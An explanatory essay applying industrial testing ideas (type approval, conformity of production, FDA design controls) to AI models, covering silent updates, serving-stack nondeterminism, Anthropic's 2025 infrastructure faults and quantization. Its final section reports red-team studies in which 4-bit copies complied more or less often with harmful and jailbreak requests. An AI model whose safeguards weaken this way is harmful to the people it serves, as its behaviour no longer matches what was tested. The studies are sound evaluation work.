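# Design change and manufacturing variation: why a tested AI model can differ from the one people use

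## Two ways a sold product can differ from the tested one

A laboratory crashes one car, or checks one heart monitor, and buyers and regulators then treat the result as true of every unit with the same name. This inference holds only if the units people buy resemble the tested article, meaning the particular unit or version the laboratory tested. A unit can differ from the tested article because the factory made that copy badly or because someone changed the design after the test. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the same inference when they publish test results for a model and people then use something that bears the model's name. Industry has long dealt with this problem, and some of its remedies may suit AI better than others.

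In August 2024, Ford recalled 4,595 Mustangs because it estimated that 1% of them had a badly made rear suspension knuckle, the casting that holds the rear wheel to the suspension. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-593* (2024), which Ford filed with the US road-safety regulator, a supplier may have misplaced a debris filter during casting, which let slag into the part and left flaws that could make it fracture. The design did not need to change. The replacement knuckles have the same part numbers as the recalled ones, and the only difference the form gives is that they "will not contain casting imperfections".

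A design change contributed to the collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 113 people in July 1981. One walkway hung directly below the other. In the plans the city approved, a single set of steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway to the lower one, so each walkway's weight passed straight into the rods. The steel fabricator's later shop drawings called for two sets, one from the roof to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one's beams. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) found that this essentially doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and that neither workmanship nor materials played a significant role. The parallel with product testing is loose because the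 city approved plans rather than a prototype, but the walkways the public used still differed from the ones approved.

### Three sources of difference

Manufacturing variation means differences between units made to the same design. A design change alters the design itself, so it is present in every unit made afterward.

American product law draws a similar line. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a statement of legal rules that US courts have widely adopted, separates manufacturing defects from design defects and inadequate warnings. Under its text, as reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". The same chapter excerpts *Ford v. Ledesma*, a 2007 case about a pickup truck whose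 rear axle came loose. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the jury instructions did not mention deviation from specifications, so jurors could mistake a design defect for a manufacturing defect.

A court asks whether a design is unreasonably dangerous, whereas a tester needs to know whether it has changed. Even a change that improves the product can leave the old test results describing a version that is no longer sold.

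The third source is configuration in use, meaning the settings, connected equipment and conditions under which a product runs. It can make a product behave differently even when there is no manufacturing fault and the design has not changed. The standard example is the maiden flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in June 1996. Its makers had carried over the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movements, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. But Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a value in the software went outside the range that a conversion step could handle, the system shut itself down about 37 seconds into the flight, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

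### A simple model

A sum brings these sources together. Write the result for unit *i*, in the hands of its user, as

Rᵢ = T + D + Uᵢ + Cᵢ + Nᵢ

T is the tested result, assuming the laboratory tested a typical unit. D is the design shift, the effect of all design changes since the test. Uᵢ is the unit deviation, how far this copy departs from its own design. Cᵢ is the configuration shift, which is the same for everyone who runs the product in the same set-up. Nᵢ is measurement noise, the variation between repeated measurements of the same unit.

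Suppose a car stopped in 40 metres in its approval test, and a later change of brake pads adds 2 metres. Suppose also that cars vary around their design with a standard deviation of 1 metre, that the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and that the configuration stays fixed. A single production car will then give a result around 42 metres, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 metres (the square root of 1² + 0.5²). If the cars' deviations are independent, averaging over several cars divides this standard deviation by the square root of the number tested, giving 0.56 metres for four cars and 0.11 metres for a hundred. Averaging does not reduce the 2 metres from the brake pads, because every car built after the change has them. A tester therefore needs only a few cars to detect the new pads, provided they were built after the change, since testing more cars of the old design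 would not reveal it.

Manufacturing variation averages out across a fleet, but that doesn't help a driver whose car has a slag-filled knuckle. If 1% of units have a flaw, a random sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time, and a tester needs roughly 300 units to reduce that chance to 5%. Factories use sampling plans for this reason.

Deviations between units are also not always independent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V766* (2026) describes Chrysler's recall of 117,904 plug-in hybrid Jeeps after engine fires were traced to casting sand in the engine blocks, which the supplier had not cleaned properly between June 2023 and March 2024. Chrysler estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. The sand was manufacturing variation because it was not part of the design, but it affected that batch much as a design change would. Testing more engines from the same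 months would not have averaged it away.

If the copies are exact, every Uᵢ is zero, and testing a hundred copies gives the same information as testing one copy a hundred times. The extra tests only reduce the measurement noise. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, made the underlying point about ordinary software in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). The document treats software manufacture as easily verified reproduction, which can yield "thousands of program copies that function exactly the same as the original", so the hard part is getting the original right.

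Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. An identical spare protects against a component breaking by chance, but on this flight both units ran the same code through the same trajectory, and both shut down. The Inquiry Board criticised a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" in the rocket's development. The same criticism applies to any safeguard that relies on a second copy to catch a design fault.

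The sum is also valid only if its terms don't interact, and at the Hyatt Regency they did. By the National Bureau of Standards' figures, the original connection with its continuous rods would have had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code, but it would still have held the people on the walkways that night. The heaviest load on any upper-walkway connection at the time of the collapse was only 31% of what a connection that met the code should have borne, so such a connection would have survived even with the altered rods. The collapse required both the weak connection and the changed rods. When terms interact like this, an estimate of the configuration shift made on the old design may be wrong for the new one, and the terms can't simply be measured separately and added.

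### The same terms for an AI model

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it computes its outputs. The weights stop changing when training ends. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes behaviour, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. A developer can therefore test one checkpoint, continue post-training and release a later checkpoint.

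A snapshot is one fixed, released version of a model with its own identifier. Customers often request a model by an alias instead, a stable name that the provider can point to a new snapshot. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while the model behind it went through several versions (Abraham and Bucknall, *Silent Updates*, 2026).

The serving stack is the hardware, compiler, number format and sampling code used to run a model's weights. The sampling code picks each next piece of text from the probabilities the model computes, usually with some randomness, which is one reason the same question can get different answers (part of N in the equation).

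The deployment configuration is everything that a provider or customer sets around the weights in use. It includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model uses before it answers. It also includes tools, filters and the routing rule that decides which model handles a request. A harness is the software that gives a model its context and tools and carries out its actions, for example by running code the model writes.

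Further post-training after the tests is a design change and contributes to D. A new system prompt or a stricter filter contributes to C. Abraham and Bucknall make nearly the same distinction, between model-layer and system-layer changes, and add a surface layer for cases such as a chatbot that behaves differently from the programming interface to the same model. They place quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run, in the model layer. It could equally be called a change of number format in the serving stack, since the provider rounds the copy in service and leaves the master weights unchanged. Everyone served from the rounded copy gets the same shift, which matters more than the label.

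Abraham and Bucknall also use the term "silent update" for a change to a deployed system that affects users and that the provider makes without a disclosure tied to a named version and date.

### The argument about what transfers

An argument about AI and industrial testing follows from these pieces. Its premises come from separate literatures, and no single author seems to have made the whole argument.

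1. Industrial conformity rules mainly guard against manufacturing variation.
2. AI weights copy exactly, so there is no manufacturing variation between copies.
3. When the AI model that people use differs from the tested one, the cause is therefore a late design change or a difference in configuration.
4. So the only industrial tools that carry over to AI are those aimed at design change or configuration.

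The first premise draws on conformity of production, in which a manufacturer or authority checks that units coming off the line match the approved type. The premise depends heavily on the word "mainly", however, because at least one large regulator has had rules about design change for decades. In its software guidance, the FDA tells device makers to re-establish validation after any change, even a small one, because a local alteration can affect the whole system.

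The second premise applies the FDA's view of programs to weights, and it is hard to dispute as a claim about files. But two machines can hold the same file and still compute slightly different outputs from it. If those differences are large enough to matter, the serving stack reintroduces something like manufacturing variation.

The third premise follows from the second only if the equation lists every source of difference, but the premise also has some independent support. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), a change made after the software's initial production and distribution introduced the defect. This evidence is old, concerns a different kind of software, and does not show how many changes did no harm. For AI, Abraham and Bucknall list many ways a provider can alter a deployed system,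 including fine-tuning, new classifiers, revised system prompts and different routing. However, they studied only what outsiders can see and did not measure changes to weights or the content of system prompts. Their work shows that providers can make such changes and that outsiders struggle to trace them, but it does not estimate the size of D or C.

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, since a tool's original purpose does not determine what else it can do. Four tools can be used to test it. Change control classifies each change and decides what evidence or approval it needs. A bridging study is a limited comparison meant to justify applying old test results to a changed product. Build identification uses an identifier to tie test results to one exact version. These three deal directly with design changes. The fourth, field sampling, tests products taken from actual sale or use.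 Exact copies remove the need to sample for bad ones, but field sampling may still be useful for AI because a sample taken after a design change includes that change, as in the invented example of the car with new brake pads.

### Falsified results and tests of the wrong thing

This argument leaves aside some other reasons a product can disappoint its buyers, such as falsified tests. In 2023 the Toyota affiliate Daihatsu admitted that it had rigged the door trim in side-collision tests for some 88,000 small cars. The trim in the test cars had a notch to reduce the risk that the door interior would break with a sharp edge when the airbag deployed, but the trim in the production cars did not (Claims Journal, 2023). That December an independent committee found further irregularities in 174 items across 25 test categories, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities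 by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Toyota also published a table of irregularities in its own certification tests, with a category for parts that differed from the mass-produced ones, including a front-door bracket in the Harrier's pole-impact test.

In the equation, the missing notch is a design shift like any other, but it was concealed. A procedure that relies on the maker to report its changes would not have caught it, whereas an inspector who bought a car from a dealer and looked inside the door could have.

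The other reason is that the test measures the wrong thing, which is a problem even if the sold product matches the tested one. For example, a benchmark of exam questions has this flaw if people use the model to draft contracts.

Ariane 5 is partly an example of this too. The Inquiry Board found that the supplier had tested the inertial unit rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. But the unit had not been tested with the new rocket's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory, and the large system simulations used software stand-ins in place of the real units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure. The loss counts as a configuration shift if the baseline is the unit's record on Ariane 4, because the trajectory was new, but as a bad test if the baseline is Ariane 5's own qualification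 campaign, because the unit that flew had passed that campaign without being tested on the new trajectory.

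## What industrial conformity rules check

The first premise in the argument about AI is that industrial conformity rules mainly guard against manufacturing variation. The rules for approving cars, the European Union's general scheme for product laws and the American rules for medical devices are detailed enough to test this premise.

### Type approval and conformity of production

Under a 1958 treaty, which the United Nations (2016) published in revised form, countries adopt common technical regulations for vehicles and parts and accept one another's approvals. A manufacturer applies to one country's approval authority with drawings and a detailed description of the type, and supplies the vehicles or parts needed for testing. A technical service, which is a laboratory or inspection body designated by the authority, carries out or supervises the tests. If the type meets the regulation, the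 authority approves it, and the manufacturer then certifies that each unit it sells is "identical with the approved product". Other countries that apply the regulation must accept the approval without further testing. Drivers in many countries therefore depend on one country's tests of a few vehicles and on the manufacturer's certification that later vehicles are the same.

The tested article need not be typical. The treaty requires the authority to use "worst-casing", which means picking the variant or version that will represent the type under the worst conditions, and recording the reasons. With the authority's agreement, the manufacturer may submit a vehicle that combines several unfavourable features and so does not represent the type. For a model with a choice of engines and brakes, the laboratory might test the heaviest version with the smallest brake discs. In the sum from the first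 section, T would then be a pessimistic figure, and one approval would cover versions that differ by design. This works only if someone can tell beforehand which version is worst.

Under conformity of production rules, the authority must satisfy itself that the manufacturer can control its production before it grants an approval. It can inspect the factory, rely on an assessment by another country's authority, or accept a certificate to ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management. For each approval, it also agrees a control plan with the manufacturer that lists the tests and how often the factory will run them. The manufacturer keeps the results for up to ten years and analyses them to check that the product stays stable, "making allowance for variation of an industrial production". If a set of samples shows a fault, the manufacturer must take and test new samples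 and correct the production process. The authority reviews these controls at least once every three years, and its inspector may choose units at random for physical tests.

Under the treaty, a country that finds that approved vehicles do not match their type notifies the country that issued the approval. If the vehicles breach a technical requirement and the manufacturer has not corrected them within three months, the issuing country must withdraw the approval, at least temporarily. It can extend the deadline once, by up to three months, if no other country objects.

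Annex IV of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) follows the treaty's procedure, often word for word. It adds that an authority cannot rely on a quality certificate alone if a member state has recently withdrawn one of the manufacturer's approvals over poor production control. Under the consolidated text (European Union, 2024), the authority must also check a statistically relevant number of vehicles and their certificates of conformity, in which the manufacturer declares that each vehicle matches the approved type. Where a test procedure allows a range of values, the authority must choose them at random within that range, which makes it harder to tune production cars to one known test.

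An older EU directive, reprinted by Lexploria, called monitoring conformity of production "one of the cornerstones" of the type-approval system. The allowance for industrial variation and the random samples fit the premise well, but these checks can catch more than bad copies. An inspector compares a production car with the approved type, and the car may fail because a worker assembled it badly or because the factory switched to a cheaper part without telling anyone. However, the inspector will notice an undeclared design change only if the tests or the inspection involve the changed part. Daihatsu's missing notch was such a change, and a routine brake check would not have revealed it.

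### The European modules

For many other products, EU lawmakers draw on *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a set of model clauses with blanks for the details of each law. It includes procedures, called modules, for showing that a product meets the requirements. Lawmakers choose modules based on the type of product and its risks, and they are supposed to avoid any that would be too burdensome for those risks.

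In module A, the manufacturer documents the design, controls its own production and declares on its sole responsibility that the products comply. In module B, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state authorises to assess products, examines the design. It can examine a specimen of the complete product, the documents together with specimens of critical parts, or the documents alone. If it examines only the documents, the approved type is a set of drawings, calculations and supporting evidence, and the notified body need not handle the product.

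Module B covers only the design, so lawmakers pair it with a module for production.

| Module | What the manufacturer does | What outsiders check |
|---|---|---|
| C | Controls production and declares that the products match the type | Nothing |
| C1 | The same, with tests on every unit | A notified body oversees the tests, unless an accredited in-house body does them |
| C2 | The same as C | A notified body, or an accredited in-house body, tests samples at random intervals |
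| D | Runs an approved quality system for production and final inspection | A notified body approves and audits the system, and may visit unexpectedly |
| E | Runs an approved quality system for final inspection and testing only | The same as D |
| F | Controls production and, for sampling, presents uniform lots | A notified body tests every unit, or a random sample from each lot |

All the production modules compare units with a fixed approved type. To show that units match it, the notified body audits how the factory makes the product in module D, but only how the factory inspects the result in module E. The most direct support for the premise in these rules is the European Union's stated purpose for sampling in module C2, which is to determine "whether the manufacturing process of the product performs within acceptable limits".

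The premise also leaves out design examination. A production check assumes that someone has already examined the design. Module B covers that examination, which is done once so that the checks in the production modules can be repeated for years.

### What a sample can find

The usual statistical method for checking lots is acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a random sample from a lot, counts the faulty units and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on that count. The best-known standard, ISO 2859-1, has tables that give the sample size and the number of faulty units allowed for a given lot size and quality level. Inspection becomes stricter after repeated rejections.

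Suppose that 5% of the units in a large lot are faulty and that the inspector tests 20. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one faulty unit. The inspector would have to test 59 units to raise that chance to 95%. If the plan allows one faulty unit in a sample of 20, the lot will pass about 74% of the time. A sample of 20 is slightly more likely to include a faulty unit when the lot is small, because it covers more of the lot. If five of 100 units are faulty, the chance is 68%.

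The probability that a sample of *n* units includes at least one faulty unit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of faulty units. For a design fault that appears in every unit, *p* equals 1.

| Share of units with the fault | Chance of finding it with 1 unit | With 20 units | With 59 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100% (in the design) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

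If the fault is in the design, one test that triggers it will find it, and testing 19 more units adds nothing. A larger sample cannot make up for a test that never triggers the fault. For example, a thousand of Ariane 5's inertial units would all have passed if tested on Ariane 4's trajectory.

Some design faults appear only some of the time. Suppose the software in a heart monitor freezes in 5% of test runs on every monitor. Twenty independent runs then have a 64% chance of catching the fault, whether the tester tests 20 monitors once each or restarts one monitor 20 times.

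A design can also produce faults that look like bad workmanship. If a part has too little margin, ordinary factory variation may push 5% of units over the limit even though every unit is within its permitted tolerances. Sampling would find the faulty units, but fixing the problem would require changing the design or narrowing the tolerances, not inspecting the factory more strictly. The share of faulty units in a sample therefore does not show whether the cause is the design or the workmanship.

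The formula also assumes that the sample represents the lot, so Module F requires the manufacturer to present uniform lots. A sample of Jeep engines made before June 2023, for example, would not have revealed the casting sand in engines made over the following months.

### Rules about design changes

The rules for cars cover changes to the approved design as well as checks on copies. The European Union's vehicle regulation requires a manufacturer to tell the approval authority without delay about any change to the details recorded in the file on the approved type. The authority then decides whether the existing approval can cover the change, possibly after new tests, or whether the manufacturer needs a new approval. Even if nothing has changed, the authority must verify seven years after the last update to the file that a type of passenger car or light van still meets all the relevant rules,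 although it need not repeat the tests.

Under module B, the manufacturer must similarly inform the notified body of all modifications that may affect the product's compliance or the validity of its certificate, and each of these modifications needs additional approval. Under European Union rules, an importer or distributor who modifies a product already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance also takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

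A carmaker must report every change to the recorded particulars, however minor, but may not have to report a change to something the file does not describe. Under module B, any modification could be reportable, but the manufacturer first judges whether it might matter. In both systems, the authority or notified body depends on the manufacturer to report changes.

For a long time, US medical device rules dealt mainly with manufacturing rather than design. The first version took effect in December 1978 and covered the methods, facilities and controls for manufacturing, packing, storing and installing devices. Apart from editorial updates, it stayed the same until 1996, when the government revised it because of evidence about design.

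The preamble to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) describes the agency's review of device recalls from October 1983 to September 1989, published in January 1990. The FDA attributed approximately 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls to errors or deficiencies in design, and it concluded that adequate design controls might have prevented them. The products ranged from chair lifts for patients to pacemakers and ventilators. A 1990 study by the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services reached similar conclusions. Congress responded in November 1990 with the Safe Medical Devices Act, which let the FDA add controls on design before production.

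Another FDA account attributes 45 to 50% of all device recalls between 1985 and 1989 to poor product design, including software problems. It also links about half of reported device failures to the traditional concerns of good manufacturing practice. The 45 to 50% range need not match the 44% figure, because the 44% counts quality problems that led to recalls over six years, while the higher range counts recalls over a shorter period.

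Design faults probably make up a larger share of recalls than of all faults. Factories had been working under production controls since 1978, which presumably stopped many bad units before anyone bought them, but these rules had no equivalent check on design. The 44% is therefore better evidence of what production checks let through than of how common design errors were compared with manufacturing errors.

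The study also covered faulty designs in general, so a pacemaker with a flaw in its original design would count towards the 44% even if nobody had altered it since its first test. In the sum, such a flaw belongs to T rather than D, although a weak test may not reveal it. The recall study supports controlling design but does not measure the harm from design changes. The FDA's later analysis of software recalls, described in the first section, comes closer to measuring that harm because it separated defects that manufacturers introduced after initial distribution.

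The rule that followed took effect in June 1997 and dealt with both kinds of problem by setting requirements for the design of devices as well as their production. The FDA waited another year to enforce the design requirements while companies and inspectors got used to them. It also changed the rule's title from "Current Good Manufacturing Practices" to "Quality System", partly to match international standards and partly because the rule now covered design, purchasing and servicing. The FDA later clarified in its software guidance that the design controls also apply to all changes to existing device software.

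The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) revised that rule and renamed it the Quality Management System Regulation, effective 2 February 2026. According to the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), the new version removes most of the old text and incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international quality management standard for medical devices. The agency considers the standard's requirements "substantially similar" to the old ones as a whole, so the change does not mean a return to regulating factories alone.

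### How much of the premise survives

Once a type is approved, routine checking concerns whether copies match it, and is done through control plans, factory audits, lot samples and surveillance visits. Authorities examine the design at the start and return to it mainly when a manufacturer reports a change. This is a judgement based on the duties in the rules, which do not show how many hours inspectors spend on designs and on copies.

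Conformity rules need to cover design changes as well as manufacturing, because the approved type is a useful standard only while someone controls changes to it. If a carmaker fits new brake pads, changes the drawing and the factory's test limits to match, and tells nobody outside the company, every car will match the drawing and pass the factory's tests. But no authority has approved the new design. Someone can discover the problem only by comparing the cars with the authority's own file, or by repeating the original test and getting a different result.

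The premise is therefore weaker than it first appears, but the rest of the argument depends only on a workable distinction between tools for dealing with variation among copies and tools for dealing with design changes. The rules provide one by separating the duty to report a change from the duty to control production. However, random factory samples serve both purposes, so a regulator that stopped taking them because the copies were exact would also lose a way to catch unreported changes.

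## How exactly AI models are copied

A regulator could safely stop sampling copies only if AI weights copy exactly, leaving no manufacturing variation. The FDA applied the same idea to ordinary software in its 2002 guidance, which treats copying a program as the easy part. The agency traced the vast majority of software problems to errors in design and development, and noted that software does not wear out.

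The agency's recall figures fit this view, since 79% of the software recalls came from changes that manufacturers made after first distributing the program. But software accounted for only 7.7% of all recalls, and the figures count defects, not differences between the tested product and the sold one. If a manufacturer retested a changed program but missed a defect, the recall is among the 79% even though the tested and sold versions were identical. The figures also don't show how many of the other software recalls, if any, involved a bad copy. They date from a time when a device usually ran its own program, whereas a large language model usually runs in a data centre, on equipment that the provider can change at any time.

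### Checking a copy of the file

The files that store a model's weights can be copied exactly. A developer can confirm that two weight files are identical by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from every bit of a file. SHA-256, a common hash formula, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different string, and the chance that two given files share one by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Someone who downloads them can compute the hash in minutes and compare it with the one the developer published.

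Anyone with a weight file can use a hash to check all of it, and can do so for every copy, whereas car inspectors test a sample and work out the odds of having missed something. Because a hash depends on the whole file, it is also useful as a version identifier.

A hash shows whether two files differ, but not whether the difference matters. Repacking the same weights into another file format changes the hash without changing the model's behaviour. Customers who use a model through a provider's interface do not have the file, so they cannot compute its hash. The hash also covers only the stored numbers, not the calculations that a machine performs with them.

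### The same weights, different arithmetic

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of calculations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. When two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

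Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time and process them in batches. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the software that runs the chips splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

The AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It gave a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting that makes the software always pick the most probable token. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, and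 all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster version of the fix, which the company had not optimised much.

Hardware can change the answers too. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics chip (GPU), two or four chips, and three batch sizes. With the common bf16 number format, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, one model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. Nine points is less than three questions on that test, and on a larger mathematics test the standard deviation was about 1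 point. The models that varied most were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, so a small early difference can grow over more text.

Averaging removed most of this variation. When Yuan and colleagues let the models pick tokens at random and averaged 64 runs of the 30-question test, the standard deviation across six set-ups was below 1 point for every model. Luck alone could explain that, since 1,920 attempts with an even chance of success would give averages with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that any set-up was better or worse on average. In the sum from the first section, these differences are mostly measurement noise, although a person who asks a question once has only one answer and can't average. The researchers did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters.

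The two groups disagree about the cause. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel threads inside the chip. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for language models, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that match to the last bit. On its account, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same answers, and the service looks random to each user only because the load keeps changing. A different type of chip or version of the software may still give a different result. If Thinking Machines is right, the randomness does not require any difference between chips of the same type.

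### Three faults at Anthropic

Rounding differences occur even when everything works as intended, but faults in the serving stack can do more damage. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping faults that affected Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and sells access through its own interface and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. It aims to give users the same quality on every platform.

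On 5 August, the system began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a coming version with a much longer input limit. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This share is much higher because one person sends many requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished extending the fix to all platforms on 18 September.

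On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to the TPU servers behind its own interface. A feature that speeds up the software then occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Answers to English questions might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect customers of Amazon's and Google's services.

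The remaining fault had a longer history. Before the software picks the next token at random, it discards the unlikely candidates, so it needs to find the most probable ones, an operation called top-k. A Claude model is too large for one chip, so the software must compare probabilities held on many chips. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. This happened because the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some steps from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers. As a result, steps that should have ranked the same token first could rank different ones first.

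In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), engineers deployed new sampling code that fixed this mismatch. They thought this solved the underlying problem, so they removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in the fast, approximate version of top-k. The bug sometimes produced completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the problem on Haiku 3.5, received complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change for all three. It then switched to the exact version of top-k, which is slightly less efficient.

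Anthropic attributes all three faults to infrastructure and describes no change to the weights, so a hash check on the weights would presumably have passed throughout.

Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not catch the faults. According to Anthropic, the evaluations missed the problems users were reporting partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

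Noise makes a fault hard to detect when it affects few requests. Suppose that normal requests succeed 80% of the time and misrouted ones 60%, figures invented for illustration. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, average success falls from 80% to 79.84%. A tester needs nearly a million questions before the fault and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. If 16% are misrouted, about 2,600 before and 2,600 after are enough. A tester who can send questions to each group of servers separately would see a 20-point gap and need only about 80 questions per group. Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken implementations, and it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

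*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse. OpenAI ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware, found slight performance problems on some of its older machines, and removed those machines. It did not publish the size of the difference. It also traced cases in which the model switched languages mid-sentence to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce, and estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. It found no single large cause for the complaints.

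### Copies at lower precision

Providers and users also change a model's stored numbers on purpose when they quantize it. A 4-bit copy allows each weight only 16 possible values and is about a quarter of the size of the usual 16-bit file. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, often made by third parties, while developers test the originals.

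Kaya gave the same prompts to three models of three to four billion parameters and to their quantized copies. In one test, Kaya made harmful requests and supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. Only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the originals' exactly, and the verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. About as many replies changed from harmful to harmless as the reverse, and no model's overall rate of harmful replies changed significantly. A single answer therefore proves little about whether a copy behaves differently overall.

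At 4 bits, two of the three models changed in opposite directions. In the same test, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, against 18.0% for the original, according to an automated judge. The increase was larger by Kaya's own labels, at 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33). Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious on jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. It complied with 34.8% of them when no opening was supplied, down from 45.0%, and it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

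Kaya then checked whether any errors of the same size would have had these effects. Random errors as large as the rounding errors moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the shift, and scaling them changed it almost in proportion. The shift therefore comes from the specific pattern of rounding, and everyone who downloads that 4-bit file gets it. A popular 4-bit format from another program, llama.cpp, shifted neither model. A 4-bit copy is best thought of as a new original, with its own hash and possibly its own behaviour, that others then copy exactly.

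Three other papers from 2026 support testing each quantized version separately. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, four of eight models refused harmful prompts significantly less often at 4 bits, by up to 18.5 points, and none refused more often. At 8 bits only one model changed significantly, and it refused more. Ordinary quality tests are a poor substitute for tests of refusal. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, the model that held up best on medical multiple-choice questions did not hold up as well on refusing harmful medical requests, although differences between models were larger than any effect of quantization. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* also concludes that quality tests alone are not enough to approve a copy. Most of the models with known sizes in these studies are small, so the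 results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

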